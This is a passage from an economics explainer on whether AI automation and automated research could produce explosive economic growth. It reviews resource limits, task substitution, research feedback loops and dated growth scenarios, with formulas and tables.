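This calculation sets σ between land and machines at 1, so enough machines can make up for any shortage of land. If σ is lower, land becomes a weak link, and the formula for unlimited productivity in the other tasks applies to it. If land's share starts at 5 percent, an unlimited number of machines would raise output 20-fold with σ at 0.5 and 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. Growth then stops unless people find ways to produce more from the same land, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the land.

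Natural resources now account for less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek report that this share is not appreciably rising. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that resources are easy to replace. Estimates of σ between energy and other inputs are often far below 1 over short periods and higher over long ones. The resource share may have stayed low because inventors kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently, and they would have to find them much more quickly if the economy grew much faster.

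The physical limits are still some way off. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. This would allow five times the expansion of Epoch AI's estimated thousandfold limit, but at 30 percent growth that adds only about six years. Growth would reach the hundredfold limit on urban land first, after about 18 years at that rate or 48 years at 10 percent. Both calculations assume that people never use energy or land more efficiently.

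Metals seem to be a smaller problem. Binder estimates that after several doublings of the economy, mining copper, nickel, lead or zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per unit of output. That would barely change the growth rate, because mining is about 1 percent of economic output. Rare-earth metals are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so Trammell and Korinek expect no permanent shortage as long as there is enough energy to extract them.

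Oil is scarcer, and with today's methods, building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. In Binder's model, switching to solar or nuclear power lengthens the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.5 years. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough, so the true slowdown is probably larger.

### The case for explosive growth

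The longest review of these arguments is Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), the full paper behind Epoch AI's summary. They count growth as explosive if world output in a year is more than 30 percent above its highest previous level, which excludes recoveries from a disaster. They give three reasons to expect explosive growth.

Ideas are nonrival, so doubling every physical input and also improving technology more than doubles output. Growth accelerates if α + λ/β is greater than 1. Estimates of the returns to research, λ/β, are about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so α only has to exceed 0.68. If land's share is 5 percent, α is 0.95. This argument holds only if machines do research as well as production.

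Their next argument works without any new technology, because the number of artificial workers could itself grow very fast. That depends on what each worker costs and how much people save. The table applies their formula for growth of 30 percent a year.

| Saving rate | Highest affordable cost per artificial worker |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | $15,000 |
| 30 percent | $27,000 |
| 40 percent | $41,000 |

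Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual cost at about $15,000, based on computing prices when they wrote and a central estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. That barely meets the condition at a saving rate of 20 percent. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000 and the condition fails at any realistic saving rate.

The estimate also leaves out robots and assumes that equipment wear is negligible. If equipment wore out at 30 percent a year, the required saving rate would double to 40 percent. But computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, a rate that would cut the cost to about a sixteenth over a decade. The second argument is therefore plausible for cognitive work and much less certain for physical work.

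Finally, automating most tasks could raise output so much that growth passes 30 percent for a while, even if some tasks always need people. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of the three arguments.

They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives. They consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low.

### Objections and replies

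Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, quotes Clancy's warning about stretching growth models too far. A decade of 20 percent growth would bring about 90 years of ordinary progress. A simplification that is harmless at 2 percent growth may be decisive at 20 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this, and it is one reason they settle on even odds. Nobody can refute the warning in advance, but it also counts against confident predictions that growth would stay slow.

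Rinehart also argues that explosive growth requires data centres to get permits without delay and businesses to reorganise immediately. This overstates what the models need. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years reduce the growth rate only slightly, and Binder's doubling times include construction delays. Rinehart's stronger point is that firms often take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Binder replies that slow adoption would postpone the boom but not prevent it, which is reasonable if new firms designed around machines can expand without waiting for old ones.

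History also suggests that a new limit may appear. Growth became about 30 times faster after the start of farming, until population stopped keeping up with output. Erdil and Besiroglu apply a simple statistical rule to this one case and estimate a 40 percent chance that some other input would stop growth from becoming ten times faster again. They lower the estimate because land, energy and capital all appear sufficient for such growth. But checking known inputs can't rule out a limit that nobody has thought of, so the reduction should probably be modest.

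The economy may also be unable to build factories and power stations that quickly. The best precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its fastest periods. Erdil and Besiroglu think twice that peak rate is feasible if AI helps with the building. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, although Binder notes that most factories take one to two years.

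Electricity and computers didn't accelerate growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu think this is a good reason to expect the same of almost any invention. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers, because earlier inventions still needed labour, which investment couldn't multiply. The exception applies only if machines can do nearly all the work.

Official statistics might also fail to record the growth, for example if AI provides many services for free. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. An error of that size would not hide growth of 30 percent.

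They judge each of their nine objections, including regulation, unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But the objections are not independent. For instance, if σ between tasks is very low, a legal requirement for human workers, customers' preference for them and the need to supervise unreliable AI would all limit growth more.

### If a few tasks stay human for good

People may keep some tasks for themselves even when machines can do them. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, religious services and the oversight of AI systems. If σ is below 1, growth would then eventually fall back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

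Output could rise a great deal before that happened. Suppose machines do all other tasks without limit, and the people who did them move to the tasks that remain. The table shows how many times larger output becomes, calculated with the earlier formula for effective labour.

| Tasks that stay human | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 20 | 89 | 36,000 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 32 | 3,200 |
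| 25 percent | 4 | 8 | 128 |

Binder uses the top-left case, in which one task in 20 stays human and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a human share of 5 to 10 percent and a σ of about 0.7 realistic for what consumers want. Jones and Tonetti use a much lower σ of 0.3 for tasks in production, which would put the gain slightly below the middle column.

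An eightfold rise in output averages 30 percent growth a year over eight years, but only about 7 percent a year over thirty. The size of the gain depends heavily on whether people change jobs. If 10 percent of tasks stay human and σ is 1/3, output rises 32-fold when workers move into those tasks, but only about threefold when nobody changes jobs.

Latham-Proença estimates growth under partial automation by setting σ at 1 and taking 18 percent a year as the growth rate under full automation. Growth reaches 12.1 percent a year if machines automate 75 percent of the tasks that people still do, and 7.7 percent if they automate half. These rates are too high for the long run if σ is below 1, because the remaining human tasks would then limit growth.

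In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, the model's income becomes infinite around 2060, but only because machines eventually take over every weak link.

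## Test whether automated research makes growth accelerate

The models of full automation mostly took the pace of technological progress as given, but AI that can do research could change that pace. In Davidson's loop, new ideas raise output, and higher output funds more machine researchers. This makes growth accelerate only if the loop outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The loop probably isn't strong enough in the economy as a whole as long as people still do most of the production, but it may well be in AI software and computer chips. Economists who start from the same theory therefore reach very different results.

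### Machines in the idea equation

In the idea equation, λ measures the gains from more research effort and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek put machines in place of the human researchers:

growth rate of A = δ · K^λ · A^(−β)

K is the stock of machines, which grows in step with output. They assume that people still limit the production of goods, so output is proportional to technology times the number of workers, A · L. The stock of machines is then proportional to A · L as well, and substituting this into the equation gives

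growth rate of A = constant · L^λ · A^(λ−β)

Better technology now makes the next idea harder to find, but it also increases the number of machine researchers. If λ is greater than β, the second effect is stronger and growth accelerates even with a constant population. If λ equals β, growth is steady. If λ is smaller, growth slows down unless the population grows.

The table shows how the growth rate changes each time technology doubles, assuming a constant workforce and λ = 1. It uses the returns to research implied by Bloom and colleagues' data.

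| | β | Constant number of human researchers | Machine researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (λ/β = 1/3) | 3 | Falls to 13 percent of its old level | Falls to 25 percent |
| Computer chips (λ/β = 5) | 0.2 | Falls to 87 percent | Rises to 174 percent |

The second row assumes that research needs nothing except chips. For the whole economy, machine researchers make the slowdown milder but don't reverse it.

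Steady growth then still depends on population. Technology grows at λ/β times the population growth rate with human researchers, and at λ/(β−λ) times that rate with machine researchers. If λ/β is one third and the population grows 1 percent a year, automating only research would eventually raise technology growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. Actual growth has been faster than either figure because a rising share of people have become researchers, which can't continue forever.

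### A surge before the slowdown

There could still be a large gain before growth settles at its low long-run rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI needed no more computation than a human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If all the chips did research, three more doublings would bring the combined effort of human and virtual researchers to about nine times today's human research effort.

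Suppose technology is growing 1 percent a year when research effort jumps tenfold and stays there, with λ at 1 and β at 3.

| Years after the jump | Growth of technology (percent a year) | Level of technology (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.59 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2.15 |

Growth ends up no faster than before, but technology has more than doubled in 30 years, which would have taken about 77 years at the old rate. The example optimistically assumes that virtual researchers can do every part of the work, including experiments.

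### Could machines get more out of research?

The estimate of one third describes human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why machines might do better. A human team grows only by adding separate brains, which exchange ideas slowly. AI developers can build larger systems as well as more of them, so λ might be higher. If ideas get harder to find partly because people can't keep large combinations of earlier ideas in mind, larger systems might also face a lower β.

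Another reason, Ekerdt and Wu argue, is that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. Without this effect, they estimate λ/β at three fifths. AI developers could avoid this decline by running many copies of their best model. But even at three fifths, automating research alone would raise steady growth only from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth.

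The returns are higher in the fields that improve AI itself. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, collects estimates of how many times a technology doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. This number corresponds to λ/β, so progress accelerates if it is above 1.

| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
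| Training systems to recognise images | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 |
| AI software, central estimate | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) |
| Chip technology, adjusted for returns that fall over time | about 4 |

Chip makers are also approaching physical limits, which would bring the chip figure below 4, though Forethought still expects it to stay well above 1. The central estimate for software is close enough to 1 that modest errors would change whether progress speeds up or slows down. If λ is 1, each doubling of software quality takes 11 percent less time than the one before when returns are 1.2, and 19 percent more when they are 0.8.

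Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that software research alone would make AI progress accelerate. Its estimate is 65 percent for chip design alone, 80 percent for AI and robots that build chips, and 90 percent for all of them together. These are judgements about what is technically possible, and they leave out regulation and other human constraints. They also concern progress in AI, which could accelerate for some time before the output of the whole economy did.

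### When machines do both production and research

The loop becomes stronger if machines also produce goods, because each additional machine then raises output directly. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out when this leads to explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek give a simpler version, with population constant:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

growth rate of A = constant · K^ξ · A^(−β)

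Here α is the share of production tasks that machines do and, if λ is 1, ξ is the share of research tasks they do. Both equations set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 1. If the stock of machines keeps pace with output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second equation shows that growth is explosive if

ξ / (1−α) > β

The table gives the share of production that machines would have to do for growth to explode.

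| Research tasks that machines do | Production share needed if λ/β = 1/3 | Production share needed if λ/β = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 67 percent | 40 percent |
| 75 percent | 75 percent | 55 percent |
| 50 percent | 83 percent | 70 percent |
| 25 percent | 92 percent | 85 percent |

Explosive growth can occur without full automation of production or research, but with the lower returns it requires machines to do far more of production than they do today, which is about a third by this measure. As α approaches 1, even a little automated research is enough. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) derives a similar condition, also with σ at 1, and finds that enough automation of production always leads to explosive growth.

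Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In the milder kind, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. In the stronger kind, a singularity, output becomes infinite by a fixed date. If the level of technology, A, first grows at rate g, and its growth rate rises in proportion to A^m, the singularity comes after 1/(m · g) years. If g is 5 percent a year and m is 0.5, that is 40 years.

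They also find that automated research can produce a singularity while people still make all the goods. This agrees with the threshold that compares λ with β, because their example assumes that β is below 1. For the whole economy, β is estimated to be about 3.

These results change if σ is below 1, as most of the evidence on tasks suggests. If machines do a fixed share of research tasks, however large, the people who do the rest eventually limit progress. One more round of automation then gives a one-time gain. But growth can stay higher if automation never stops, because a fixed number of researchers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, as workers do in production. If machines take over a share x of the remaining research tasks each year,

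growth rate of A = (λ/β) · (growth in the number of researchers + x / (1−σ))

With σ at 0.5 and λ/β at one third, automating 10 percent of the remaining research tasks each year would add 6.7 percentage points to the annual growth of technology. This growth is fast but steady, so it isn't explosive in the strict sense. It requires the supply of machine research to grow faster than 20 percent a year. Computing capacity currently grows much faster than that, but it couldn't do so indefinitely unless output also grew faster.

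### Sectors that improve one another

An economy-wide average hides large differences between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into a network of sectors, where research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive.

The network contains two loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector helps another. For example, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. In the economic loop, research raises output, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

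A simplified example shows how sectors can cross the threshold together. Suppose the number of effective machine researchers equals software quality times chip quality times the number of chips, and chip purchases are proportional to economic output. The table sets σ to 1 and uses illustrative numbers, not the paper's calibration.

| Sector | Research that machines do | Returns to research (λ/β) | Effect of 1 percent more machine researchers on their own number |
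|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 100 percent | 0.9 | 0.90 percent |
| Chip technology | 5 percent | 4 | 0.20 percent |
| All other technology, through higher output | 5 percent | 0.32 | 0.02 percent |
| Total | | | 1.12 percent |

In the first row, 1 percent more machine researchers eventually improve software by 0.9 percent, which is equivalent to 0.9 percent more researchers. Software alone would fall short of the threshold of 1. But chip research has such high returns that automating 5 percent of it raises the total above 1. Each increase in machine researchers then leads to a larger one, and growth accelerates. Forethought adds up the returns of different loops in the same way.

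The economic loop hardly matters in this example because people still do most of the production. Raising α from one third to 0.95 would increase the last row's contribution from 0.02 to 0.32.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and the other sectors 5 percent automated, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. That short time is less surprising given how fast AI software already improves. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 15 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take less than seven years in total.

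Real output can't become infinite, so six years is the longest the model's assumptions could hold. Forethought treats accelerating growth as the steep part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as a technology approaches its physical limits. The simulation also doesn't predict when software research will become fully automatic. Its result is sensitive to the returns in software and chips. If they total slightly less than 1, growth surges and then fades instead of exploding.

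The result leaves 95 percent of research outside software to people, but Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn it if task automation advances fast enough. The logic is the same as with continuous automation in Aghion and colleagues' model, where people move to the tasks that machines can't yet do. If σ is below 1 and automation in the sectors outside software stops at 5 percent, the remaining human work will eventually hold those sectors back.

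*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, compares this result with Jones's work, in which weak links keep growth from accelerating as much as one might expect. Growth also becomes rapid in Jones's work once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, so the disagreement is mostly about how quickly that will happen. Trends in AI software give little guidance on this, because the slowest tasks are likely to be in laboratories and factories.

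### Why another model finds almost no effect

Korinek co-wrote both the six-year simulation and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. In the second paper, AI-driven research adds very little by 2030 to the stock of ideas that makes people more productive at every task.

| Scenario in 2030 | Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | Growth of the stock of ideas (percent a year) |
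|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.67 |
| Modest change | +0.07 percent | 1.69 |
| Substantial change | +0.20 percent | 1.76 |
| Extreme change | +0.61 percent | 2.02 |

The numbers are small because the model sets research spending at the same share of GDP with or without AI, 3.5 percent in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2030. AI can therefore raise research effort only by raising GDP, which in the extreme scenario is 32 percent higher than it would otherwise be. An increase of that size raises a growth rate of 1.67 percent somewhat, and a few years of slightly faster growth have little cumulative effect.

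Korinek and colleagues set λ/β at 0.35, so if research effort stayed that far above its old path, the stock of ideas would eventually be only about 10 percent higher. Most of the increase would take decades.

If machine researchers instead made effective research effort ten times as large, and the model's other values stayed the same, the stock of ideas would be about 13 percent larger after one year than without AI. The result therefore depends much more on the assumption about research effort than on the difficulty of finding ideas.

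Their value for β is also less suitable for machine researchers. It includes an adjustment for rising wages, because a given budget hires fewer people as wages go up. Machine researchers don't earn wages, and without the adjustment λ/β would be about 0.54, which is higher but still well below 1.

| | Korinek and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Research sectors | One for the whole economy | Several, which improve one another |
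| How AI adds to research | Through higher GDP | Through automation, better technology and higher output |
| Effect of research on AI itself | None, since each scenario fixes AI's progress in advance | Better AI speeds up further research |
| Can growth become explosive? | No | Yes, if the loops are strong enough |

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge their estimate is probably a lower bound. The progress they assume in each scenario already includes any gains from AI that improves itself, so the model can't show where those gains come from. They also assume that physical tasks hold research back, and they look only as far as 2030. The low figure is reasonable for industries that have to test new products before selling them, but much less informative about AI software, where a new idea can be in use within weeks.

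### Experiments and proofs

Most sciences depend on experiments as well as thinking. Aghion and colleagues apply Baumol's cost disease to growth as a whole and argue that the essential activities that are hardest to improve may determine how fast the economy grows. Experiments are an obvious candidate for one of these activities.

Forethought assumes that human thinking accounts for 60 percent of the inputs to chip research. Under the weak-link formula, unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort by 48 percent if σ is 0.3, or to 2.5 times its current level if σ is 0.5, assuming nothing else changed. The gain would be larger if displaced researchers moved into laboratory work or if AI reduced the number of experiments needed. Even so, a million extra virtual engineers would achieve far less than a million extra engineers who also had equipment.

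Mathematics needs no laboratory, and it advanced extremely fast in 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on October 18 and the next day translated it into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm without human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science about how hard certain logic problems are.

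These results show that AI can produce important new ideas, and can do so quickly when the work requires only thinking and checking. This makes it more likely that experiments, rather than a shortage of good ideas, will limit the pace of progress in fields such as medicine.

But the proofs are weak evidence about whether research accelerates. Nobody has measured how much extra computing each new result required, so we can't tell how fast mathematical ideas get harder for AI to find. A proof also adds nothing to economic output until someone finds a use for it.

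### Computing power

AI research does need experiments, but they run on computers. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it. If the number of chips stayed the same, virtual researchers would soon have more ideas than they could test. Eth and Davidson allow for this in a review that Forethought cites, and estimate that the returns to software research are between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold.

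The latest evidence from inside a laboratory supports both the optimistic and the cautious view. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders had typically assumed. Large improvements in software are therefore possible without ever larger training runs.

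Yet Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if developers need a lot of computing power to discover better algorithms, even when the final training run is fairly modest. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Companies also bought far more chips and hired more researchers over the same period, so this progress doesn't show what would happen if only the number of researchers increased.

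This obstacle will probably slow the software loop rather than stop it. Developers can test ideas on small models, and AI might learn to choose better experiments. The supply of chips is also growing quickly, although that growth depends on factories, electricity and investors' money. If software research needs ever more chips, its pace will depend increasingly on the economic loop, which will remain weaker until machines do much more of the production.

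### Experience, time and profits

Trammell and Korinek point out that inventors also learn from what happens when people use a product. AI models improved rapidly in recent years partly because developers could train them on the enormous amount of human experience recorded on the internet. Further progress may require data on what people learn at work, which comes from economic activity. If this data is a weak link, the useful output of research would depend on the size of the economy, however many virtual researchers there were. The relevant threshold would then be the economy-wide one, which automated research alone does not reach.

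Some research also has to happen in sequence. A five-year drug trial takes five years whether ten people or ten thousand analyse the results. If this is the main constraint, the growth rate of technology has a ceiling, and more researchers only bring it closer to that ceiling.

The historical data can't rule this out. Bloom and colleagues measured the ratio λ/β, which can be the same whether both numbers are high or both are close to zero. Chip makers may have needed all their extra researchers to keep up Moore's law, or those researchers may have made little difference. In the second case, the high returns in the table would not be real. Trammell and Korinek note that machines could face a lower penalty for working in parallel than people do, and that better hardware might reduce it further, though how much further is speculative.

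Faster progress could also discourage inventors. A company that develops a better product earns extra profits only until a rival overtakes it. If AI shortened that period from ten years to one, many projects would no longer be worth the investment. Trammell and Korinek describe an example by Aghion and colleagues in which invention takes two stages and AI speeds up only one. Successful inventors then lose their lead sooner, and growth slows.

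This effect depends on research remaining expensive. If AI cuts the cost of an invention as much as it cuts the profits from it, firms have as much reason to invest as before. Shorter-lived profits are therefore a more serious obstacle in fields such as medicine, where trials would stay costly, than in software. Governments can also pay for research directly, as they do in Korinek and colleagues' model.

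A surge in research could accelerate growth permanently even if its direct effect were only temporary. Trammell and Korinek point out that it would bring forward the development of machines that can do the rest of the economy's work, including the manual work of building chips and running experiments.

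## Put dates on the scenario

Most growth models describe what happens once AI can do certain work, but not when that will be. To add dates, economists have to assume how quickly AI learns to do more tasks, how quickly firms use it for them, and how much each use saves. In the fastest versions of three recent models that do this, growth reaches 23 percent in 2027, 15 percent by 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. The dates differ largely because one model fixes the spread of AI in advance, another ties it to how fast machines improve, and the third lets investors choose the pace.

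### AI and its use in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its newest model scored 41.3 percent. Human-level AI would score close to 100 percent. The best system still falls short on more than half of the projects, but the gap is closing fast.

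Prices are falling quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. The drop was much steeper for one PhD-level science test, where the cost of scoring 75 percent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. At the average rate, an AI system that costs ten times as much to run as a worker earns would match the worker's wage in about 11 months. An employer would still have to pay to fit the system into its work, and that cost falls much more slowly.

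People use AI for less work than it can do. In a Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues rely on, 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, so larger firms were more likely to use it. In the surveys that Nick Bloom presented, the figure was 78 percent, probably because they reached different firms and counted more kinds of use. Both figures overstate how much work AI does, since a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only a few tasks and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for only 10 percent of the work it was suited to.

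### Three scenarios for 2030

Their model starts from three quantities:

- Tasks affected are the share of all work, measured by wages, that AI can usefully do.
- Use is the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
- The gain is how much AI raises productivity each time. The model measures it in logarithms, so a gain of 0.45 multiplies productivity by e^0.45, or about 1.57.

All the 2030 values refer to the start of that year, only three and a half years after the starting point.

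| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected (percent of all work) | 14 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Use (percent of those tasks) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Gain per use (logarithm) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Work done with AI (percent of all work) | 1.4 | 4 | 12 | 30 |

The starting value of 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude at work. Each occupation's score is the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly. Where Claude only assists a person, the use counts half. Korinek and colleagues call the 14 percent conservative, partly because the data are from late 2025. The starting gains come from field trials and from firms that use AI heavily, and are about a quarter of the gain Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude.

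In the model, the tasks affected by AI and the use of AI both follow S-shaped curves between 2026 and 2030, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Tasks affected can't exceed 62.4 percent of all work, the share of workers in cognitive occupations. The model then calculates the effect on the economy.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (percent above the no-AI path) | – | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
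| GDP growth over the past year (percent) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP (percent above the no-AI path) | – | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Capital stock (percent above the no-AI path) | – | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months of ordinary growth by 2030. Growth in the substantial scenario is slightly faster than the 4.7 percent the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, which has no precedent, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

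Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. They say none can be ruled out today, because almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. With the mid-2026 values, AI has raised TFP by only about 0.3 percent so far, too little to stand out in the official statistics.

They also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. When fed into the model, their answers imply a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the implied gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent. The survey didn't ask for GDP forecasts, so these figures were calculated by the model from people's views about the technology.

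### Why GDP rises more than productivity

The substantial scenario is easy to check by hand. By Hulten's theorem, the gain in TFP is roughly labour's share of income times the three quantities in the model:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

AI affects 30 percent of work, people use it for 40 percent of that work, and each use brings a gain of 0.45. The model measures tasks as a share of wages, and wages are 60 percent of income, so the calculation also multiplies by 0.6. The product is about 3.2 percent. The exact solution is slightly lower, at 2.9 percent, and faster research brings the total to 3.1 percent.

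GDP rises by 8.3 percent, more than twice as much, because firms add capital. Three quarters of AI use in this scenario is automation, in which machines do the task outright. When a firm automates a task, all the money it spent on wages for that task goes to machines instead, even if the saving is small. Demand for computers and other equipment therefore rises much more than productivity. The return on capital rises from 6.5 to 7.0 percent a year, which encourages people to invest until the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger.

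The contributions add up when measured in log points. TFP adds 3.0 points, and the extra capital adds 5.4 because capital is 12.9 points larger and earns about 42 percent of income. Slightly higher unemployment subtracts half a point. The total is 7.9 or 8.0 points, depending on rounding, which corresponds to a GDP gain of 8.3 percent.

More than half of the gain therefore depends on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide that much capital, but point out that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which companies can finance from all over the world and install within a year or two.

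| Rise in capital for each 1 percent rise in its rental price | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6.4 percent | 21.3 percent |
| 3 percent (their choice) | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| Unlimited | 10.0 percent | 43.3 percent |

### The extreme scenario falls short of human-level AI

The wide range of results comes from differences in three inputs. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, tasks affected rise 2.5-fold, use rises threefold and the gain per use rises 2.7-fold. Multiplied together, these make the effect on TFP 20 times as large, so a forecaster who is moderately more optimistic about each input can predict a much larger effect.

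In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50 percent of all work in 2030, which is about 80 percent of cognitive work. Human-level AI would affect all cognitive work, which is the ceiling of 62.4 percent of all work. If nothing else changed, the simple multiplication would give a TFP gain of 18 percent instead of 14. If people also used AI for every cognitive task, the gain would be 30 percent. In this model, GDP in 2030 depends more on how widely firms use AI than on whether it reaches human level by then.

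The model leaves out robotics, so physical work stays with people. This is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. The S-shaped curves also mean that 15 percent is the growth rate during a transition. Once firms use AI for most cognitive work, growth from this source would slow unless the gain per use kept rising quickly.

### Growth over the following decades

Jones and Tonetti look much further ahead and include physical tasks. In their simulations, the spread of AI depends on research rather than being set in advance. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks. Output then rises and pays for more research.

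The two main simulations differ in how fast machines improve. In both, 1 percent growth in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive at their tasks. The same growth makes machines 4.1 percent more productive in the simulation where AI continues past patterns in private business, and 10 percent more productive in the one where every machine improves as quickly as computers have.

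The numbers are still changing. Jones showed newer results in slides from May 2026. The slides don't label the years, but the points seem to match those in the March draft. Bayesian Investor also dates the 13 percent figure to 2040.

| Growth of income per person (percent a year) | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Past patterns continue, 2075 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Machines improve like computers, 2030 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
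| Machines improve like computers, 2040 | 9.6 | 13.0 |

In the slow simulation, growth takes half a century to rise by about half a percentage point. The dates in the fast simulation are probably several years too early, even on its own assumptions. It begins around 2020, and growth in the March draft starts at 4.2 percent a year because machines throughout the economy are already improving as fast as computers. The actual economy has grown much more slowly since then. If machines began to improve that quickly only at the end of 2026, the path would shift six or seven years later, and income would become infinite in the mid-2060s instead of just before 2060.

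Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the loop between ideas, automation and output. Jones and Tonetti summarise it in one number:

Φ = (λ/β) · (θ_people + 0.57 · θ_machines)

The two θs are how much people and machines improve for each 1 percent increase in ideas, and 0.57 is roughly the ratio of capital's income to labour's. With returns to research (λ/β) of one third, Φ is 0.95 if past patterns continue and 2.06 if machines improve like computers. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and approaches Φ/(1−Φ) times the population growth rate if Φ is below 1.

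With population growth of 1 percent, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. Even the simulation of past patterns is therefore heading for very rapid growth, though extremely slowly. This long-run rate is less reliable than the path over the next few decades because it is so sensitive to the assumptions. It would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90, and growth would explode if Φ were slightly above 1. If the population stopped growing, a Φ of 0.95 would lead to no long-run growth.

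Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. Machines may take over all of them, never take over the last 3 percent of all tasks, or keep getting closer without finishing. In the slow simulation, this choice makes no visible difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first case. In the second, it falls toward the 0.5 percent a year at which people improve, and in the third it keeps rising gradually.

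### How soon could robots do the rest?

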